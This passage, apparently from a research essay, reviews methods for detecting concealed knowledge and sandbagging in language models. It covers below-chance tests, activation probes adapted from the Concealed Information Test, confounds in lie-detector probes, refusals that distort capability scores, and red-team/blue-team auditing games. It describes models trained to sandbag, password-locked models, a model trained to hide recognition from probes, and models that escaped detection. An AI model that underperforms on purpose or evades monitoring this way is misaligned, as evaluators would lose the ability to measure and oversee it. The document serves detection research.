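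The study's planned test gave a less clear result. It required Llama to choose the same letter in both orders for more than half of the questions, but Llama did so for only 37.3%. It chose the same option text, in its new position, for 19.7%. If the two answers to each question had been related only through Llama's general preference for some letters, about 31% would have matched by letter and about 8% by text. Llama's choices therefore still depended on what the options said. Its accuracy of 21.7% in the original order, about twice chance, also suggests this.

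The 4.3% shows how a preference for certain positions can look like avoidance. A tester whose answer key contained too many As would have found a score well below chance and might have concluded that Llama was avoiding right answers. Randomising the order of the options for each question prevents this, because choosing by position then gives an expected score equal to chance.

In Cacioli's *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the same 2,000 questions under ordinary instructions and six kinds of instruction to do badly. One told the model to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one, as a clinician would expect a feigner to do. Given this instruction, the two models instead chose option I for 99.9% and 87.4% of the questions. Their accuracy was 9.9% and 12.8%, close to the 10% expected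 from guessing. Both also always chose I when Cacioli gave them only the answer format and no question.

Other instructions had less extreme effects. When told simply to underperform, the two models gave 49.6% and 64.3% of their answers at a single position, but they were still more likely to answer a question correctly if they had done so under ordinary instructions. A skewed distribution of letters therefore does not mean that a model ignored the questions.

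### What larger models might do

All these models date from 2024, have at most 8 billion parameters, and are far less capable than current frontier models. Cacioli also ran them in a compressed form and, in the main trials, always took the most probable answer. The results therefore do not show that a larger model would default to one letter. A more capable model could probably follow the two-step instruction, and its score might then fall far below chance.

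However, a more capable model could also aim for a more plausible score. The students who mixed right and wrong answers understood what the test was meant to detect, and a model that understands this could do the same. In one auditing game that Cacioli cites, models trained to sandbag imitated weaker models well enough to evade detection based on accuracy. Neither a chance score nor an even spread of answer letters would be reassuring about such a model.

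A below-chance score from a large model would still be informative if the tester had randomised the options. Cacioli's studies don't establish how often hidden knowledge would produce such a score, because every model was openly told to do badly. Models that learned to withhold particular answers in training may behave differently.

### A reversed readout

A model can also score below chance because it links the information it has registered to the wrong answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) calls the step from internal information to an answer the readout. He asked six open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. He tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that makes it an assistant. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

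Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred "AI" to "human" as its answer, averaged over both orders of the two options. After post-training, sensitivity ($d'$) was negative for 13 of the 18 values from the plain prompt, although several were very close to zero. The lowest was −1.01, for Qwen3-8B on the newspaper segments, and it fell to −1.30 when the model received the same question in its usual chat format. At −1.30, Qwen's preference for "AI" would be stronger for a random AI text than for a random human text only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of the models' activations separated the same kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats and 2.66 for the newspaper segments.

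A general reluctance to answer "AI" cannot explain this, because it would shift only the criterion. To see what can, let $x$ be a model's internal evidence that a text is AI-written, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Suppose the preference for answering "AI" is $y = wx + b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$d'_{\text{answer}} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}\; d'_{\text{internal}}$$

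The result does not depend on the bias $b$, and its sign depends only on the weight $w$. With an internal $d'$ of 1.35 and $\sigma = 1$, the answers have a $d'$ of 0.95 if $w = 1$ and −0.95 if $w = -1$, although the model has the same information in both cases.

Ordinary scoring would often not have shown the reversal. In 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A model that always answers "human" gets half of a balanced set right, the same score expected from guessing.

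### How a readout becomes reversed

Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chats as signs of AI writing, a reasonable stereotype that was wrong for these messages. Signs of AI authorship also differed between kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments gave a negative $d'$ when Laubrock applied it to the chats. A model that uses one fixed rule may therefore be right about one kind of text and systematically wrong about another, even if it isn't reversing a correct internal judgment.

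Laubrock then produced a reversal without training the model to avoid the right answer. He fine-tuned an OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 questions about whether news articles were written by people or AI. The answers to these questions were all correct in one version and random in another. The table gives the $d'$ of the resulting models' answers.

| Texts judged | No added questions | Correct answers | Random answers |
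|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct answers made the model much better on three kinds of text and worse than chance on the chats. Probes still separated the chats in the trained model about as well as before, with a $d'$ of 1.32. The model's answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained on news, compared with 0.04 when the training answers were random. The model had apparently learned to apply the signs of AI-written news to messages where they pointed the wrong way, and nothing in its training had rewarded it for hiding anything.

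Laubrock found an even clearer reversal with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." When the statement came before the question, the Apertus base model had a $d'$ of −2.13, so it would rank a true statement above a false one only about 7% of the time. With the question first, its $d'$ was −0.88, even though a probe at the point where the model forms its answer separated true from false perfectly. The model seems to have judged whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". Concealment is unlikely, since the model had not yet received any assistant training, and the first stage of that training corrected the answers.

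These models are also fairly small, and Laubrock cannot share the German texts. The result for negated statements is easier to check because it uses public data.

### A below-chance test for the 1989 question

To use this method on a censored model, a tester could write 100 four-option questions about the 1989 protests and randomise the order of the options. None of the options should repeat the official account. For example, a question might ask on which of four dates in May 1989 the government declared martial law. The tester should analyse refusals separately and not count them as errors.

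The same questions should then go to a model that is unlikely to have learned the answers. If it also scores 14, the wrong options probably mislead models that have not learned the answers. A matching set of questions about 1911 would help detect a general misreading of the format, which should lower scores on both sets. A model that avoids right answers only about 1989 should do badly only on the 1989 set.

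Suppose the censored model scores 14 on questions about 1989 and well above 25 on questions about 1911, while the less informed model scores about 25 on both. The censored model would then very probably have information about what happened in 1989, and that information would be making it choose wrong answers more often. The score would not show whether it was withholding the right answers deliberately, since a trained habit could have the same effect.

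## Whether internal signals can tell hiding from not knowing

A below-chance score can reveal hidden knowledge only if the model chooses wrong answers. If it refuses, or mixes right and wrong answers well enough to score at chance, its outputs may look the same as those of a model that never knew. Police face a similar problem when suspects deny knowing anything about a crime. In 1959 the psychologist David Lykken published a method for such cases, now called the Concealed Information Test, which checks whether a suspect's body reacts more strongly to true details of the crime than to false ones. In September 2026 Hiskias Dingeto adapted the test to language models, measuring activations instead of bodily reactions.

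### The Concealed Information Test

The examiner asks a question that only someone involved in the crime could answer. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* gives the example of the colour of a stolen bag. The suspect hears or sees the true colour among several plausible decoys while the examiner records skin conductance, which rises with sweating. A suspect who knows nothing about the theft would react most strongly to the true colour only by chance, with a probability of 20% if there are five colours. Over six such questions, the probability of this happening at least four times is 1.7%.

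Ben-Shakhar (2012) writes in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* that the test is usually explained by the orienting response, an involuntary reaction to anything that matters to a person. The test therefore detects recognition rather than lying. American police generally prefer a different polygraph test, which asks suspects directly whether they committed the crime. That question may alarm an innocent person as much as a guilty one.

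The test uses skin conductance as an indirect measure, as McGinnies did when he flashed taboo words at students. But a word like "whore" could make anyone sweat, whereas the colour of a bag means something only to a person who knows about the theft, so the decoys provide the control that McGinnies lacked. The test also avoids the dispute over unconscious perception, because a guilty suspect consciously knows the answer and is refusing to give it.

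In Lykken's first experiment, some people committed one or two mock crimes and others committed none. The test detected 88% of the guilty and misclassified none of the innocent. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a later meta-analysis with an average hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Across the meta-analysis's 80 laboratory studies, skin responses separated people with and without the knowledge by an average of 1.55 standard deviations. If the responses are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a randomly chosen person with the knowledge would score higher than one without it about 86% of the time.

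The test has done worse with real suspects. In the two field studies that Ben-Shakhar reviews, both based on Israeli police cases, it wrongly implicated only 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The examiners asked few questions, about two per suspect, and ran the test straight after another polygraph examination, which may have dulled the suspects' reactions.

Other weaknesses would remain even with better procedures. Innocent people may learn details of the crime from the news or the police, and guilty people may forget them. After a week or two, people in mock-crime experiments tend to remember the weapon but not the picture on the wall. Suspects can also hide recognition by biting their tongue or recalling something exciting whenever they hear a decoy. In *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements*, countermeasures reduced the area under the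 ROC curve from 0.81 to 0.57, which was not significantly better than chance.

### From skin responses to activations

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) keeps the question and the decoys. The tester gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the model's activation at the last token of each option. This gives one vector per option, $\mathbf{x}_{q,j}$ for option $j$ of question $q$. The tester selects which layer to record from by trying each one on held-out questions.

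The tester next needs a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each of these, the tester subtracts the average activation of the decoys from that of the correct option, $c(q)$, and then averages the differences:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(\mathbf{x}_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q - 1}\sum_{j \neq c(q)} \mathbf{x}_{q,j}\right)$$

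where $k_q$ is the number of options. Dingeto calls $\mathbf{w}$ the recognition direction. To test a new question, one projects each option's activation onto it, $r_j = \mathbf{x}_{q,j} \cdot \mathbf{w}$, and takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises. The last step compares that option with the model's actual answer, $\hat{y}$:

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

A large $D$ means that the model gave an answer with a much lower score than its top option.

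This invented example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose that on one known question the correct option has the activation (4, 1) and the decoys average (1, 1), and that on another the correct option has (2, 3) and the decoys again average (1, 1). The differences are (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their average, $\mathbf{w}$, is (2, 1). The tester then asks when the Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing in 1989.

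| Option | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 15 May | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 20 May (correct) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| 25 May | (1, 1) | 3 |

If the model answers "10 May", $D$ is 5 − 2 = 3, which suggests that it recognised the right date and gave another. If it answers "20 May", $D$ is 0. A model that had never learned the date might have scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3, so $D$ could not exceed 1 whatever it answered.

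The tester can calculate $D$ for a new question without knowing the answer. Police in Japan similarly use the Concealed Information Test to search for facts they lack, such as where a murder weapon is. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) moved a dot across a map in front of 81 people, some of whom knew the location of a fictional terrorist attack. Only the informed people's skin conductance rose as the dot passed that location.

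The method also needs little data. In one model, a direction fitted to only ten known questions picked out 82% of concealed answers. Directions transferred well between subjects. One fitted to questions on hazardous knowledge identified the correct option on 81.5% of general-knowledge questions. A tester could therefore try fitting a direction to harmless history questions and applying it to sensitive ones.

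### Hidden answers and unlearned answers

Dingeto tested the method on models that gave wrong answers to questions they could answer. Some had instructions to deceive, and others had learned in training to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger or password. The table shows how often the highest-scoring option was correct, with questions whose answers the models did not know as a baseline. Guessing would give a rate of 0.25.

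| Model | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to deceive | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, locked with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before unlearning | 0.85 | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B, after unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

If there are only two options, a probe can find a concealed answer by a shortcut: it can detect which option the model plans to give and pick the other one. Dingeto's two-option probe scored 0.985 but fell to chance when fitted on honest answers and tested on deceptive ones. The recognition direction passed the same test with more than two options.

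The fall from 0.85 to 0.39 came from unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's representations of the material to be forgotten. Recognition was then about as low as on questions the model had never been able to answer. Unlearning had a similar effect on biology questions in Qwen2.5-7B, where recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.36, but only a partial effect in Zephyr-7B, where it fell from 0.91 to 0.46. These results support the main claim that the readout stays high when a model hides an answer and drops when training removes it.

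The loss was only roughly specific to the unlearned subject, although Dingeto describes it as specific. When he removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

Distinguishing hiding from ignorance on individual questions, as a tester needs to do, is harder. Dingeto fitted the direction on the original model, before any training to sandbag, and used $D$ to rank the sandbagging model's wrong answers. A concealed answer ranked above an unknown one 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a detector that used only the model's behaviour, such as its confidence in its answer. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unknown questions as concealed would catch about 20% of concealed answers with $D$ and 13% with behaviour alone.

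A single question therefore gives weak evidence, as it does with human suspects. If a model hid the answers to ten questions on a subject, and the errors were independent, averaging $D$ over all ten would detect this more than 80% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. But the errors may well be correlated, because a model may process all ten questions in the same unusual way.

The internal readout's advantage over behaviour also varied between models. On the password-locked model, the readout scored 89.2% and behaviour 84.5%. On a third model, trained with a technique called circuit breaking, they scored 84.8% and 86.0%. Combining the two gave the best result on both models. Dingeto reports that the readout is most useful when a model gives false answers confidently, because its behaviour then looks honest. But that experiment compared concealed answers with honest correct ones, not with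 ignorance, so it does not establish how well the readout tells hiding from not knowing when a model is confident.

### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can find information in activations that does not affect the model's behavior. To test whether the recognition direction affects answers, Dingeto added it to the activations at the tokens of a wrong option. Gemma 2 then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, and phi-4 chose it 12.2% of the time. As a control, he added at the same tokens the direction that makes the model output the option's letter, and this had no effect.

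The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the recognition direction affects the model's choice. The letter control is weaker evidence, because a model chooses its letter at the end of the prompt, and a signal for that letter in the middle of the question may have no effect. The model also chose a different option from the steered one more than 80% of the time, and removing the direction did not show that it is necessary. The direction appears to be one of several influences on the answer.

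### Wrong answers are not refusals

In all these experiments, the models hid what they knew by giving wrong answers. Dingeto did not test refusals, so it is unknown whether the readout works on a refused question.

The formula for $D$ does not apply to a refusal, because there is no answer to compare with the top option. A tester would have to use the top score, $\max_j r_j$, instead. Dingeto used this measure for trivia questions without answer options, where the candidates were answers the model had given under different conditions. For a model trained to sandbag, the measure ranked a concealed answer above an unknown one 77.6% of the time. But a model that refuses under every condition would supply no candidates, so the tester would have to write them.

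There are reasons to expect internal signals to have some success in telling hiding from not knowing. A language model processes the answer options before it writes anything, so a later refusal cannot change the activations for those options, although refusal training may have changed how the model processes the subject. Shrivastava and Holtzman have already used activations to predict statistics that models refused to give. However, the models Epifantsev and colleagues tested almost never refused multiple-choice questions, so the tester may have to use an open-ended question to find out whether the model refuses and a multiple-choice version to find out what it recognises.

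In an experiment on the 1989 protests, researchers could fit the direction on harmless history questions, then compare recognition between questions the model refuses in open-ended form and questions it answers. As in the below-chance test, they would also need to test a model that probably never learned the answers, to check that the decoys are not too easy to rule out.

### Salience and belief

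The recognition direction separates correct options from decoys on the questions used to fit it, but it may be tracking something other than what the model takes to be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known version of this objection. Its main target is contrast-consistent search, a method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that looks for knowledge without using correct answers.

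Contrast-consistent search gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then looks for a probe $p$ that treats the two versions as opposites and is confident about which is true. For each question, the probe minimises

$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $x^+$ is the activation for "Yes" and $x^-$ the activation for "No". The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it does not, and let the probe output $h$ for "Yes" and $1 - h$ for "No". The first term is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is also 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. The loss is perfect even if $h$ records only whether the question contains a particular word.

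The proof leaves open which feature a probe will find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them had learned to detect the final word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the content of the review. The team concluded that such methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. They expect better methods to have the same problem, because a model has to represent the beliefs of many people to predict what they write, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth.

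Dingeto argues that comparing options within a question avoids the objection. This comparison removes anything that all the options share, such as the subject. Using known correct answers also prevents the direction from following an arbitrary word, and a test using only the options' text found just 30% of the concealed answers. But some features that vary between options usually coincide with the truth, such as whether a claim is common in the training data or whether an exam would mark it correct. On most history questions, the official Chinese account, the most common account and the true one agree. They may differ on questions about 1989, and a direction fitted on questions where they agree could follow any of the three there.

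*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens with supervised probes too. The researchers had three models play characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an orthodox Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 answers. Most earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the models' normal ones well. But the false answers always came with a character's instructions, which made them easy to spot. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions, several probes did much worse. In Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, where 0.5 is chance, so it mostly ranked false answers as more truthful.

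They traced part of the problem to probes scoring replies higher when they followed instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong reply "[11]", which followed the formatting rule, above the correct reply "(13)", which broke it. The exception tended to give reversed results in general. A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the true answer disobeyed an instruction, scored 0.98 on the characters' answers and got a perfect score on this test.

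The result matters for censored models because they are trained to repeat an official account, much as the model was instructed to play the Party member. A probe that tracks obedience could mark the official account as true even if the model also represents what happened. Training the probe on better examples can correct for a known confusion of this kind, but others may remain. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.17 when both kinds of answer followed the same character's instructions.

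### When the signal is missing

Dingeto acknowledges that the readout cannot distinguish knowledge that training erased from knowledge the model never had. This limit matters little to a tester who only wants to know whether a model can answer now, but it matters more to a developer checking whether unlearning worked, because brief further training can sometimes restore knowledge that seemed to be gone.

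A flawed readout can also produce a weak signal. In Gemma 3, Dingeto's method at first found only 38.9% of the concealed answers, because a few dimensions with very large values dominated the calculation. Putting all dimensions on the same scale raised this to 73.5%. A tester who stopped at the first figure might have concluded that the model knew few of the answers. Any test that finds no recognition therefore needs a positive control, such as questions that the same model openly answers correctly. Dingeto included one for the unlearned model, and the readout still worked, scoring 75.1%.

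Even a readout that passes such a control can fail on deceptive answers. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either. On conversations with rivals, where the two are always opposite, such a probe scored 0.006, almost perfectly reversed. That could look as though the model had stopped representing the truth, but a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may simply have found a copy of it.

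Dingeto's direction has the same ambiguity, because he fitted it on questions that models answered honestly, where the correct option is also the one the model is about to choose. The direction still identified the correct option when models lied, so in those models it was tracking more than the planned answer. It would need to be tested separately on refusals.

Developers could also train a model to defeat the readout. Dingeto trained one to answer correctly when given a trigger, answer wrongly without it, and keep the correct option from standing out in its activations. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 0.34, close to the baseline of 0.31, although the model still answered 71% of questions correctly with the trigger. More complex probes did no better. But without the trigger the model got only 11% right, when guessing would have given 25%, so the forced-choice test detected knowledge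 that the probe missed. This is a good reason to use both. A model that also scored at chance might escape both.

### Trained answers without a hidden belief

There may also be no concealed belief to find. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, might have come to represent it as green, or might just have learned what to say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that most existing models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes caught 96% to 100% of a lying model's deceptions but missed a model that believed its own false claims.

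Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden fact before they denied it. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the newly trained models. The researchers concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

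### Probes on censored political answers

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) obtained better results with much more training data. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements a model believes to be false. The training data consisted of about 163,000 conversations, mostly ones in which the assistant's last reply either agreed with or contradicted something already established. To judge a new reply, they asked the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in either "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

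In one test, five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3 answered the 90 questions on censored subjects from Casademunt and colleagues many times each, and a Claude model judged how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. On the five models with at least 9 billion parameters, all four kinds of probe ranked a false answer above a truthful one at least 98% of the time. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 61% to 80%.

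These figures are impressive for probes not trained on censored answers, and they suggest that the larger models represent some official claims as false. They are less conclusive, however, because the researchers used only answers that the judge rated almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, which left out 81% to 92% of the total. Each model's truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, so a probe that reacted to how sensitive a subject was could have scored well without detecting falsehood. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would rule this out.

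Asking the models directly sometimes worked nearly as well as using the probes. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and measured how much more likely it was to answer "No" than "Yes". This measure ranked Kimi K3's answers perfectly and scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the model types that Cooney and colleagues had trained, and did better on most of them. Their lowest score, 0.63, was on a model that deliberately failed maths questions in English and denied doing so. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model failing a maths question. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have represented its denial as false. If so, a probe can miss a hidden ability because the model does not connect that ability with the question it has just been asked.

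The political test excluded refusals, and a probe for false statements would have little to detect in most of them, because a refusal such as "I can't discuss that" makes no claim about 1989. But "I do not know what happened" is a false statement if the model knows. Such a probe might therefore help distinguish feigned ignorance from honest abstention, but a tester would first have to check it on harmless questions that a model had been told to pretend it could not answer.

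## When withheld knowledge counts as sandbagging

Dingeto's internal readout or a below-chance score can show that a model has an answer it does not give, but not why the model withholds it. Sandbagging in the sense of strategic underperformance requires intent as well as knowledge, so a model that refuses the 1989 question out of trained habit is not sandbagging, even if it has the answer.

To count as sandbagging, a model that withholds knowledge must also appear unable to do the task. An open refusal withholds the answer too, but an evaluator can see that the model declined, so they can count the refusal and investigate.

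### How refusals distort a capability score

Even open refusals can mislead an evaluator who counts them as errors. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 70 right. It scores 49% if refusals count as errors and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. Had it answered everything, it might have got none of the 30 right or all of them, so its accuracy on the whole set is somewhere between 49% and 79%. With $k$ correct answers and $r$ refusals among $n$ questions,

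$$\frac{k}{n} \;\le\; \text{accuracy on the whole set} \;\le\; \frac{k+r}{n}$$

The figure of 70% is correct for the whole set only if the model would have got 21 of the 30 refused questions right.

*JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as errors, so every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its score by declining the hard ones. This makes sense for an exam, but in a test of dangerous knowledge it makes a model look less capable the more it refuses. The upper bound on what the model knows matters more there, because a user who bypasses the refusals may get the answers.

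Leaving refusals out of the score can also give odd results when a tester compares prompts. Suppose a new wording leads the model to answer 20 of the 30 questions it had refused, 8 of them correctly. It now has 57 correct answers instead of 49, but its score on answered questions falls from 70% to 63%. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that grade other texts, reports worst-case bounds for this reason. In one task, one model declined a quarter of the items and another declined none.

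Test results for Claude Fable 5 show how large the distortion can be. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested the model in the summer of 2026, before Anthropic retrained its biology filter (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). The table gives results from four of their eight tests, with bounds calculated from their figures.

| Test | Refused | Score with refusals as errors | Score on answered questions | Bounds |
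|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 79.7–97.2% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65.0–85.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text only (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 57.7–70.1% |
| RareBench (rare diseases, first diagnosis) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 0.4–99.7% |

With refusals counted as errors, Fable 5 scored lower on MedQA than GPT-5 and two older Claude models, which scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. But the questions it refused were mostly easy. It missed 258 questions, 222 of them by refusing. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly. Even if all 36 of Fable 5's wrong answers were among those 215, its refusals included at least 179 questions (81% of the 222) that all three other models got right.

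Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 is limited by its willingness to answer, not its ability. They are probably right about its ability, although they compare its score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all questions. "Willingness" is less accurate, because every RareBench refusal under the main prompt was an empty response with a code indicating that the API had stopped it. On MedXpertQA, 39 of the 305 refused responses contained substantial clinical reasoning before the block. A separate filter probably caused these refusals, so a large gap between what a model can do and what it shows need not involve any decision by the model.

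The refused questions may also differ in kind from the rest. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on 181 tasks in checking and analysing life-science data, grouped into 32 families, and it completed only 108. It refused every task in 12 families and none in 16. The refused tasks were only slightly harder for eight other models than the completed ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fable 5 refused all ten data-checking tasks on protein structure, which were easy for the other models, but completed all four tasks in a much harder genetics family. *DISCERN* therefore left Fable 5 out of its ranking.

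They also calculated that if Claude Opus 5 took over the refused tasks, the combination would score 74.9, slightly below the 75.6 for Opus 5 alone. A blended score like this describes a service that a customer might buy, but is weak evidence of what Fable 5 knows. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the evaluation company Artificial Analysis published blended scores for Fable 5 when a substitute model answered about 8% of its tasks. Another company, Vals AI, published one set of scores with the substitute's answers and one without.

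### Underperformance without a refusal

If the model in the worked example had answered the 30 questions wrongly instead of refusing them, the evaluator would have recorded a score of 49% and had no reason, from the record, to suspect that the true figure might be as high as 79%.

A developer can create such a gap on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against its use in developing frontier language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying it expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and change little except the model's effectiveness at that work. Users would still have received a response that seemed helpful. A tester measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research might therefore have recorded a low score with no refusal to explain it, and the intention behind that score would have been Anthropic's. Anthropic soon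 made the safeguard visible, and according to the change log of its system card, the new version passes the request to an Opus model.

Hidden underperformance might also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that if developers train a model to stop refusing openly, it may learn to do badly without saying so. If refusals fell from 30 to zero but the number of correct answers stayed at 49, the model might be withholding the same answers less visibly, or it might never have known them.

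### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could tell these cases apart. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed, and a blue team of similar size had to identify which models underperformed and on which tasks.

The red team password-locked its sandbagging models, like one of the models Dingeto tested, so that it could prove they still had the ability. The password had to raise a sandbagging model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. A benign model's accuracy had to stay within five points of the original model's, but the red team could give it odd, harmless habits such as switching languages while reasoning.

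The blue team knew none of this history but could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew to be benign. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
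|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one set of security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Even the correct classification of Oak was partly luck. The team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it was not, and 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the security challenges, where it was. These percentages probably overstate the team's real confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a benign one.

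The blue team's most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, so the team was comparing the model with itself. The extra layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected it to perform better and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

Transcripts were of little help in detecting sandbagging. Some sandbagging models escaped behavioral detection, while benign models were falsely accused. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts on a science test thought Baobab's score of 49.9% might be deliberate because it was so close to 50%.

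Prompting misled the blue team most. The team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than a benign one. But benign models often improved as much, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. When a model improves after its prompt is changed, this shows that the first prompt did not bring out its best performance, which is common in benign models.

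Deception probes did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to some of Baobab's harmless habits. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the red team had supplied the password.

Training on the task was the most effective method. The blue team fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores then rose above the level it reached with its password, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges, but an analysis after the game found a gain of about 35 points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13, so most of that gain was not performance the red team had hidden.

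Benign models also improved after training. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the example. So a large gain after training is only weak evidence that a model had underperformed on purpose. Taylor and colleagues still recommend training models on the task before a dangerous-capability test, because training restores the score regardless of what lowered it.

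Two further results suggest that sandbagging and refusal can work separately. The blue team trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the hidden tasks did not recover. Earlier studies had more success with this approach, often using examples closer to the tests. After the game, the researchers also examined features in the activations of the original Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak. The original model's most active feature on the tests had an automatic label about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken this feature for a sign of withheld answers.

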